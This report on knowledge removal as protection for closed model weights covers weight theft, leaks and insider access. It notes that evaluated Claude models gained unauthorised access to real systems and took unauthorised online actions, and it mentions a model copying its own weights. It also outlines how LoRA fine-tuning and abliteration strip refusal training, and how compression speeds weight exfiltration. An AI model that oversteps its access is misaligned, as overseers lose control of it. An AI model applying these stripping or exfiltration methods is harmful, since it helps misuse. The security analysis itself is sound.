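# Knowledge removal as insurance against theft, leaks and insider access to closed model weights

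## Which safeguards still work once closed weights are lost

Knowledge removal methods leave an AI model without chosen knowledge, such as how to enhance pathogens, while preserving its other abilities. Much of the research concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download. The same methods could protect closed models, whose weights stay with the developer and its hosts while everyone else uses the model through a service. Developers of closed models already have several safeguards against misuse, but most depend on the developer keeping sole control of the model. The main reason to remove knowledge as well is that someone could steal the weights, leak them, or misuse access from inside the company.

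### What weights are and where the safeguards sit

A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights until the model does well at its task. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into stages. In pre-training, the model learns its broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines how it behaves. The result is a file of weights. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, as saying that a thief could in some cases use the full model for a tiny fraction of that cost.

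As long as the weights have not been stolen or leaked, the developer controls the model. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) points out that the developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model, and can see who is using it and for what.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that act while the model runs. Refusal training is baked in, because after pre-training the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests, which changes the weights. Safety classifiers are external programs on the developer's servers that screen what goes into the model and what comes out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, list other places to monitor, including the computing hardware, the model's internal computations and the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer.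 Account checks (who may sign up, what they may use, when the developer bans them) also run on the developer's servers. None of these safeguards deletes knowledge from the model. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, refusals and classifiers guard against dangerous outputs but leave the stored knowledge as it was.

Developers stack these layers because any one of them can fail. According to developers' own figures for models up to mid-2025, attackers given ten tries to get around a new model's safeguards with specially designed inputs succeeded about half the time. Stacking helps when the layers fail separately, but losing the weights can disable most of them at once.

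### Theft, leak and insider use

In a theft, an outsider such as a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group copies the weights and runs the model in private. There are few holders, but they may be very capable. A leak makes the weights public, so any number of people can hold them. Most of these holders are amateurs, but they can use the work of the few experts. In insider use, an employee, contractor or partner runs the model on the developer's own hardware for their own purposes, and the weights never leave. An insider who takes the weights out has committed a theft or caused a leak. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) adds the possibility that a model copies its own weights to an outside server. The outcome then depends on who ends up with the copy.

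| Safeguard | Theft by an outsider | Leak to the public | Insider use on the developer's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Comes with the file, but the thief can strip it cheaply | One person strips it and shares the result | Strippable; the insider may also find an internal version without it |
| Safety classifiers | Gone | Gone | Work on the ordinary service; loading the weights directly can bypass them |
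| Monitoring of use | Gone | Gone, apart from what people do in public | Partly works: the developer can still log jobs and access |
| Account checks and bans | Gone | Gone | Work only when the company grants or revokes access |
| Updates and withdrawal | Gone | Gone; hosting sites can delete some copies | Work once the developer notices |
| Need for hardware | Stops poorly equipped thieves | Weak, since others can host the model | No obstacle |
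| Knowledge removal | Depends on the cost of teaching the knowledge back | The same, but one success can serve everyone | Also depends on keeping complete versions out of reach |

Classifiers and account checks are marked "gone" because they run on the developer's machines beside the model, and a thief has no reason to install them. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) similarly states that programs guarding inputs and outputs remain useful at deployment but cannot stop someone who holds the weights from changing the model. Google DeepMind (2025) gave this as a reason for stronger security, writing that access to weights "allows removal of most safeguards".

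Insider use is harder to judge. An insider who uses the ordinary product is subject to the same classifiers as a customer, but one who loads the weights directly may face none. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires adequate deployment safeguards before the external release of a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability for misuse, but not for internal deployment or further development. Its requirements for securing the weights apply in both cases. A company may still screen its own staff voluntarily.

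An insider may not have to remove a model's refusal training, because the developer may already have a version that doesn't refuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) used one as a benchmark for experiments at OpenAI. It was a "helpful-only" version of the company's closed model o3, which complies where the public version would refuse. Researchers have good reasons to keep such versions, since refusals to answer test questions hide what a model can do. But for insider risk, the number of people who can load a helpful-only model probably matters more than how firmly the public model refuses.

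### Why refusal training fails although it is in the weights

Refusal training travels with the file, but it protects a stolen copy less well than it protects the service, because the new holder can keep training the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023) that fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of data) usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact. A little more training on a task that uses those abilities brings them back.

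*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) was an early demonstration that fine-tuning can undo the safety training of a large model. The model had 70 billion weights, and Meta had given it a good deal of safety training. Lermen and colleagues generated a synthetic set of harmful instructions with compliant answers and trained the model on it by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction beside them. A layer that computed h = Wx now computes h = Wx + BAx, where A and B are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. B starts at zero, so the model begins unchanged. They also stored the frozen weights at reduced precision to save memory. The work used one graphics processor (GPU) and cost less than $200, including generating the data.

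Before the change, Llama 2-Chat 70B refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%) on the team's own test, and afterwards it refused 5 (0.6%). The altered model also refused 5 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench. Its general abilities changed little. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion. The experiments counted refusals and did not assess whether the answers would have worked. Removing refusals gives the attacker whatever knowledge the model contains. Lermen and colleagues considered this a limited danger in 2023 but expected it to grow.

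The computing time needed to remove safety training has since fallen. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts it at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Some attacks don't use conventional fine-tuning. A model represents the text it is processing as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and its refusals depend heavily on one or a few directions in the space of those vectors. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) describes how an attacker uses this in a method practitioners call abliteration. The attacker collects the directions as the columns of a matrix R, then replaces each weight matrix W that writes into the vectors with (I − RRᵀ)W, where I is the identity matrix. This erases W's output along the refusal directions and keeps the rest.

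Proud and Fram tested whether developers could train refusals to resist such attacks. They taught copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse questions about film directors. Some copies got ordinary refusal training, while others learned to refuse even as the experimenters removed the refusal direction. Under abliteration, which removes that direction, the hardened copies still refused between 89% and 99.9% of the time, and the ordinary copies never refused. But this resistance did not carry over to fine-tuning, which broke the refusals in all six copies by the first measurement, after eight training steps.

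*TamperBench* (2026) found similar results in a wider sample. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some with special defences, and found that current defences added during alignment (the training that shapes a model's conduct) largely failed. Larger size does not seem to help, as *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the difference in behaviour between a safety-trained model and the same model with its safeguards removed often widens as models grow.

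Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can experiment on them, but there is little reason to think closed weights behave differently. Wallace and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts. This "mild" tuning brought its refusals to near 0% without lowering its score on a test of graduate-level science. They also gave o4-mini, a closed model, the same anti-refusal training so that they could compare the two models' knowledge of biology. They assumed a worst-case attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but that budget was for making the model more capable in dangerous fields, which takes much more work than making it stop refusing.

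### What else outlasts a loss

Anyone who obtains lost weights still needs hardware to run them. According to Lermen and colleagues, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 70 to 80 gigabytes of GPU memory at 8 bits per weight, and at least 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The leading closed models are presumably much larger. This hardware requirement is a real obstacle for an amateur who finds a leaked file, a modest one for anyone with money to rent machines, and none for an insider who can already use the developer's machines. The obstacle is also smaller after a leak, because one person with enough hardware can offer the model to others.

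Some safeguards sit outside AI systems and do not depend on who holds the weights. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences customers request and check who the customers are. Bengio and colleagues count both among the measures against AI-assisted biological attacks. Cyberattacks have no close equivalent, and potential victims have to protect themselves with patched software, multi-factor logins and backups.

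The developer can also mark the weights with a hidden pattern that helps investigators identify a copy later. Making these marks survive changes to the model is an unsolved problem, and they help trace misuse but don't prevent it. Hosting sites can take copies down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy keeps it.

### Three kinds of knowledge removal

In data filtering, the developer removes documents on the dangerous subject from the training data before training, so the model never learns the material. These documents are hard to find among hundreds of millions of others. O'Brien and colleagues use a keyword search, which takes little compute, and then run a small classifier on the documents it flags. Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who also wants a version with full knowledge of virology, say for a vetted laboratory,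 has to train that version separately.

Unlearning trains a finished model further to remove unwanted knowledge, for instance by scrambling the internal vectors that dangerous text produces, while training on other examples to preserve its remaining abilities. A developer can apply unlearning after a test reveals a dangerous ability, without repeating the pre-training. However, the developer has to delete or guard the original weights, because a thief who takes them gets the dangerous knowledge too.

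A removable module is a set of weights that holds knowledge of one subject and that the developer can later remove. GRAM, a method from the consultancy AE Studio and Anthropic, adds neurons to every layer of the network and groups them by subject. When the training text is about virology, the general weights are frozen and only the virology group learns from it, so that the knowledge collects there. The developer can then delete that group from the public version and keep it for trusted users. Because the developer deliberately keeps the complete model, whether a thief gets the virology knowledge depends on whether that group was stored with the other weights.

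### The insurance argument

Put together, the case for removing knowledge from closed models has five premises:

1. A closed model contains knowledge that would substantially help someone to cause severe harm.
2. Loss of its weights is likely enough to matter. *(To be tested.)*
3. After a loss, classifiers, monitoring and account checks mostly stop working, and the holder can strip refusal training cheaply.
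4. Knowledge removal takes the dangerous knowledge out of the weights, and removed knowledge stays removed. *(To be tested.)*
5. The harm this averts outweighs what removal costs the developer and its legitimate users.

If all five hold, developers should remove the knowledge before any loss occurs, since they cannot do it afterwards.

The third premise is well supported for theft and leaks and somewhat less so for insiders. The first has at least the support of the developers' own caution. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. How well the fifth premise holds varies by subject. Few customers need help with enhancing pathogens, but many pay for the same coding skill that finds security holes for an attacker.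 Anthropic concedes that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. But removal also protects the ordinary service, because it leaves less for a user to extract after talking the model out of its refusals.

"Stays removed" in the fourth premise cannot mean forever because, as Proud and Fram observe, an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. Removal can only make the knowledge harder to get back. Their test therefore requires that the model's best score on the removed subject stay below a set threshold, across every attack within a given budget and every way of putting the question, while the abilities worth keeping drop by no more than a set amount. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* applies a much stricter standard to models with serious weapons capabilities, calling a leak disastrous unless the safeguard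 is virtually certain never to fail, even against attacks invented later. This standard has some merit, because a thief can keep the file and wait for better methods. But imperfect protection can still be worthwhile. A removal that a state could reverse in a week might still defeat nearly everyone who downloads a leaked copy, at least until somebody publishes a restored one.

The second premise depends on facts about companies and their attackers. Leaks and insider access have happened, but as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND's scale, which rates a developer's security by how capable an attacker it can withstand, helps assess the risk of future thefts. The second and fourth premises also have to hold for the same holder of the weights, because removal that stops only amateurs does little good if only states are likely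 to get them.

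## Leaks and insider access: LLaMA, Miqu and Claude Mythos Preview

The weights of at least two language models have become public after their developers shared them only with chosen outsiders and someone passed the files on. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems. In a third case, in 2026, unauthorised users gained access to a far more capable model through a contractor's systems, but they never obtained its weights.

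### LLaMA: a week of restricted access

Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, in late February 2023. The company described the release as "further democratizing access" to AI research, but according to the news site CyberScoop, researchers had to apply for the weights and Meta decided case by case who got them. Approved researchers ran the model on their own machines, so Meta had no way to screen their prompts or see what they did with it.

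The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread quickly by torrent. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to others, so a company cannot stop the sharing by asking one host to delete the file. Someone also submitted a change to Meta's own code repository that would have added the torrent link.

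Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in the files a unique identifier meant to help Meta trace anyone who shared them. Several days later the torrent still worked, and Meta had taken no visible action.

LLaMA was a base model that had only been pre-trained, so it had no refusal training to remove. It continued whatever text a user gave it, but making it follow instructions took little further work. Within weeks, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version fine-tuned to do so. They withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, so Alpaca is better evidence of what someone with LLaMA's weights could do than of what anonymous downloaders did. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that careful researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors used the leaked copy.

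The article focused on the harms of spam, scams, propaganda and disinformation. It still favoured openness, on the grounds that earlier open models had so far done much more good than harm. Knowledge removal would have done little to prevent these harms, because writing a convincing scam email takes a general command of language, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model. Removal would matter more if a model containing knowledge of how to enhance pathogens leaked in the same way.

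### Miqu: a customer's copy of a Mistral model

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. The files came without a developer's name, but VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that the model used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company, and that one researcher wondered whether "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

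Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said the files were a quantised and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had "trained and distributed quite openly". The company had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers. Pre-training had finished about four months before the leak, on the day Mistral released its first public model in September 2023.

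The leaked model was also good for its time. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it mostly matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had openly released, in users' first tests, and was second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark. These were quick tests by enthusiasts, but they suggest that customers had received a model close to Mistral's best.

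Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", although Mistral could have asked the site to take the files down. The watermark may have helped Mistral identify the customer responsible, but by then other people had the files. Someone had already produced an unquantised version, and the researcher who had guessed at the name expected fine-tuned versions to follow.

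Mensch could joke about the leak because Mistral had itself given away a model of similar strength. Leaking a model with serious weapons knowledge would be more dangerous, and removing that knowledge might have worked well in a case like this one. A developer who supplies weights to a business usually knows what the business wants them for, and very few customers need virology. Mistral could have kept the complete model and sent out a reduced one. The leak would then have spread only the reduced version, and the protection would have depended on how hard it was to teach the missing knowledge back to the model.

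Both leaks are weak evidence about how likely the leading closed models of 2026 are to leak. The developers of these models mostly sell access to a service instead of sending customers the weights, so far fewer outsiders have a copy to leak. The companies that host the models are the main exception.

### Claude Mythos Preview: access without the weights

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in tests, across every major operating system and web browser, and had written working exploits for some of them. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set it to work overnight and had complete exploits in the morning.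 Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations. This programme, Project Glasswing, aimed to let defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model.

Unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the first day. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that they belonged to a private Discord channel whose members gather information about unreleased AI models. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group reportedly combined that person's access with a guess about where the model was located, and reached it through an outside vendor's environment. They based the guess on Anthropic's past practices, which they knew about from an earlier leak at the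 AI training startup Mercor.

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that they had access. What they did with it is less certain. They reportedly described themselves as curious, and Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's finding that they had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity.

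Because the weights stayed where they were, Anthropic could still log requests, revoke accounts or shut off the vendor's access. The reports do not show how well these controls worked. The group had been using Mythos for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote two days later that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic said it was "investigating a report" of unauthorised access, so it is unclear whether its own monitoring had detected anything. It also said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond the vendor's environment.

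Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of the investigation. It is also unclear from public accounts whether safety classifiers were screening the group's requests. Even if they were, classifiers set up for vulnerability researchers would presumably have allowed much of what an attacker would ask.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". That is plausible, given the number of organisations involved. He also said that if a Discord group could get in, China already had, and he may be right, but the incident is not evidence of it.

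Knowledge removal fits this case badly, because the partners had the model for its dangerous skill. Defenders and attackers need much the same help finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a preview of Mythos to identify and patch 271 of them. Without that skill, Mythos would have been safer in the Discord group's hands but of little use to Mozilla. Reserving the skill for trusted users would not have kept it from the group either, because they reached the trusted users' version.

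Removal could still have limited the group's access to knowledge in other subjects. Project Glasswing's partners did not need knowledge of how to enhance pathogens, so a version of the model without it would have served them equally well.

### Employees accused of taking trade secrets

Several court cases since 2024 concern employees who took confidential material from AI developers and other technology companies. The best documented case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then began founding his own. In December 2023,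 less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its GPU systems, the networking hardware between them, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The Justice Department's list does not include weights. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, so he was after the means of training models, which knowledge removal does not protect.

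Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts against Ding. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stand, although the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing. The US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s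 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

After the January verdict, the case looked like one of an insider working for a state, the kind of holder that removal is least likely to stop. The August ruling on espionage makes it look more like one of an engineer trying to start a company with his employer's documents. Even so, the "feeble" effort lasted about eleven months.

The second case is a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. Li had helped train its model Grok and had access across the company's technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 he renamed and compressed confidential files on his work laptop, then copied them to storage he controlled. He received the last payment for selling about $7 million in company shares the same day, and resigned three days later with a job offer from OpenAI. xAI found the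 copying 17 days later, on 11 August, during a routine review of security logs. According to the complaint, Li admitted the theft in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present.

xAI's complaint lists model weights among its trade secrets but describes what Li took only vaguely, as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with features better than ChatGPT's. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) later described an accusation that he stole the "entire code base". In a related suit against OpenAI, xAI listed Grok's source code and architecture, its training and safety-tuning methods, and the design of its computing clusters, according to a law firm's summary, Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. None of these descriptions mentions weights, but Li's access was so broad that this is only modest reassurance.

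At a hearing in September 2025, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI for the second time, without leave to amend. She held that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

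The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2026) of a former Google hardware engineer, her husband and her sister concerns security designs for phone processors. Prosecutors allege that the engineer sent more than three hundred files to a messaging service between August 2021 and July 2023, when Google caught her through its monitoring. They also allege that the defendants sometimes photographed documents on a screen to avoid detection.

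An employee can't photograph a model's weights, and copying them would create far more network traffic than copying documents, because even a compressed model of Miqu's size takes up tens of gigabytes. Taking weights unnoticed is therefore probably harder than what Ding did. But if someone managed it, late discovery would harm the developer more. When xAI noticed the copying after 17 days, it could still demand its files back and go to court. In the same time, someone with a model's weights could strip its refusals, use it and pass it on.

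### Authorised use without safeguards

Some people do not need to steal a model or bypass its safeguards, because their work gives them access to a version with the safeguards off. Wallace and colleagues, for example, used a helpful-only version of o3 at OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed other examples in 2026 when it reported on tests that had gone wrong. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that models in cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

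Outsiders also use such versions. One outside evaluation partner ran the tests in the four incidents that Anthropic describes. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. The model then took unauthorised actions online. In these cases the models misbehaved, not the testers, but a dishonest tester would have had the same unprotected model.

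The reports also give some idea of how well a developer can check such use afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents. A fourth, from January, came to light in August in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including logs from its own red team, which probes its models for dangerous abilities. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else as serious. Anthropic was looking for misconduct by its models, but the same records could expose a person who misused one. They would not cover someone who loaded the weights outside the logged systems.

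Knowledge removal can protect these versions only if they lack the knowledge too. For cyber skills, testers and defenders will usually want the complete model, so the developer has to trust someone with it.

Developers disclose little about who can use a model without safeguards or load its weights directly. Anthropic's reports reveal some purposes of this access and some outside testers, but Anthropic published those reports because tests had gone wrong. It is hard to find public figures from any leading developer for how many employees, contractors and partners have either kind of access. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is trusting a dozen people or several hundred, or how much it matters whether its security commitments cover insiders.

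## Theft by outside attackers: how well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their weights

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of 5 on RAND's scale for protecting model weights. At level 3, a developer can keep out cybercriminals but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The Financial Times also quoted Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined both companies' security, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what it takes to stop a state like China.

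Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment. An outside review can overrate or underrate a company's security, because the reviewers do not see its secret defences or the weaknesses it has not noticed.

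Anthropic largely agrees with its critics on the central point, though. Faisal reports that in August the company called its security insufficient for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that bar and that it is investing heavily to meet it. The case against OpenAI depends more on Rosen and the newspaper's unnamed sources.

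### RAND's five levels

In a 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five groups by skill, staff, time and money, and defined each security level by the strongest group a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
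| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

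The gaps between security levels are very uneven. An SL5 attacker may spend a hundred times as much as an SL4 attacker, and states also have spies, legal powers and hacking tools that money alone doesn't buy.

The researchers also counted 38 distinct routes to a developer's weights, through software, staff, suppliers or the building. An attacker needs only one, so a company with excellent network security may still fall short of a security level because it screens its contractors badly. This may be part of what Rosen meant by "not even fully".

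*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) lists what Rosen thinks moving up the scale would take: isolating systems from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers, and less access for employees. These steps could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and its own specialists. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to".

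OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring people from US intelligence to counter state espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). These hires may know how a foreign intelligence service would plan an operation, but they can't by themselves isolate a network or replace an untrustworthy supplier.

Another problem is that RAND measured attackers in people and dollars before AI could do much of the work. Anthropic observed in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that adversaries using AI can work faster and against more targets "with fewer resources". Ten criminals with a strong model may now be able to do what took a much larger team in 2024. Defenders have the same models, so it isn't obvious who gains more. But a company that keeps the same defences from year to year is probably moving down RAND's scale.

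### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Until 2026 it tied a model's dangerous abilities to lists of required protections called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. These levels don't correspond to RAND's by number. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered theft by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams. It also covered state programmes that attack many targets with broad, known techniques. It did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

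Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a developer could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

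Anthropic said it made the change because the few employees who might be able to steal the model did not change the risk much. The biological threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any question, was more likely than theft to bring that about.

This reasoning is based on how many people could steal the model, but the harm depends on how many could use it afterwards. One person leaked LLaMA's weights, and within days anyone could download them. Anthropic may still be right that a jailbreak is more likely than theft, since it doesn't require stealing the model. But that doesn't make the risk from theft small, and developers can't recall a published file the way they can patch a jailbreak.

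There was also a dispute over whether Anthropic met even the narrower standard. The disagreement was about who counts as a sophisticated insider, which the policy defined as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request access for a limited time. Anthropic's models run in data centres that other companies own. In an online exchange, a critic argued that the definition therefore covers hundreds of people outside Anthropic, some with interests opposed to Anthropic's, although few readers of the policy would think of them as insiders. Someone on Anthropic's side replied that the partners don't have thousands of people with authorised access to weights. The critic answered that what mattered was how many people could physically or digitally reach the machines, whether or not they were authorised.

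The standard required Anthropic to have strong defences against staff at a cloud host if they count as a corporate espionage team, but not if they count as sophisticated insiders. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic kept its promise without knowing who can reach the machines. The critic seems right that most readers would have expected the promise to cover more.

Anthropic has admitted that its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosures.

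### What the current policy says

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, no longer lists controls for future models. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that theft won't make individuals and small teams much more dangerous; precautions against opportunistic theft |
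| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
| Automate the work of top research teams, including in AI | Ambitious research projects on security; logging of all critical AI development, with AI searching the logs for threats | Security roughly in line with SL4, and protection against even the most privileged insiders |

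SL4 appears only among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It explains that overall risk depends on several developers, and that if one paused to add protections while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

That argument is more convincing for pausing development than for guarding weights. A company that secures its own model prevents the theft of that model whatever its rivals do. It gains less if a thief can take an equally good model from a competitor, and the measures Rosen lists would slow the company down. But slower development is an ordinary business drawback, and it's odd to treat it as a reason why a company can't act alone.

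In the policy, Anthropic does make some promises that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon match that model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their level of protection or delay development until it does.

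The recommendation for automated research also has a mismatch between its goal and the security level it suggests. It calls for a strong argument that stealing the weights wouldn't make anyone, including teams "backed by top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and suggests that this would probably mean about SL4. On RAND's scale, SL4 stops a leading state's standard operations, but a model that could automate AI research would surely be a target of its top-priority operations, so the goal as written seems to require SL5.

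### How compression speeds up a theft

Their size is one of the few natural protections that weights have. A file of several terabytes takes a long time to move, and a developer can make theft slower still by limiting how fast data can leave its secure machines. Anthropic announced such limits when it put ASL-3 into effect.

A January 2026 study found that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 before sending them out, with only small trade-offs. This reduced the time for a theft from months to days. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that still runs quickly, but a thief needs to unpack the copy only once, on their own machines, so it hardly matters if unpacking is slow.

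The arithmetic is simple. If the file has size S, the attacker compresses it by a factor c, and data leaves at a rate r, the transfer takes

t = S / (c × r).

A trillion weights at 16 bits each would fill a 2-terabyte file, which would take about 23 days to send at 1 megabyte a second. Compressing the file sixteenfold, to an average of one bit per weight, would cut that to about 35 hours.

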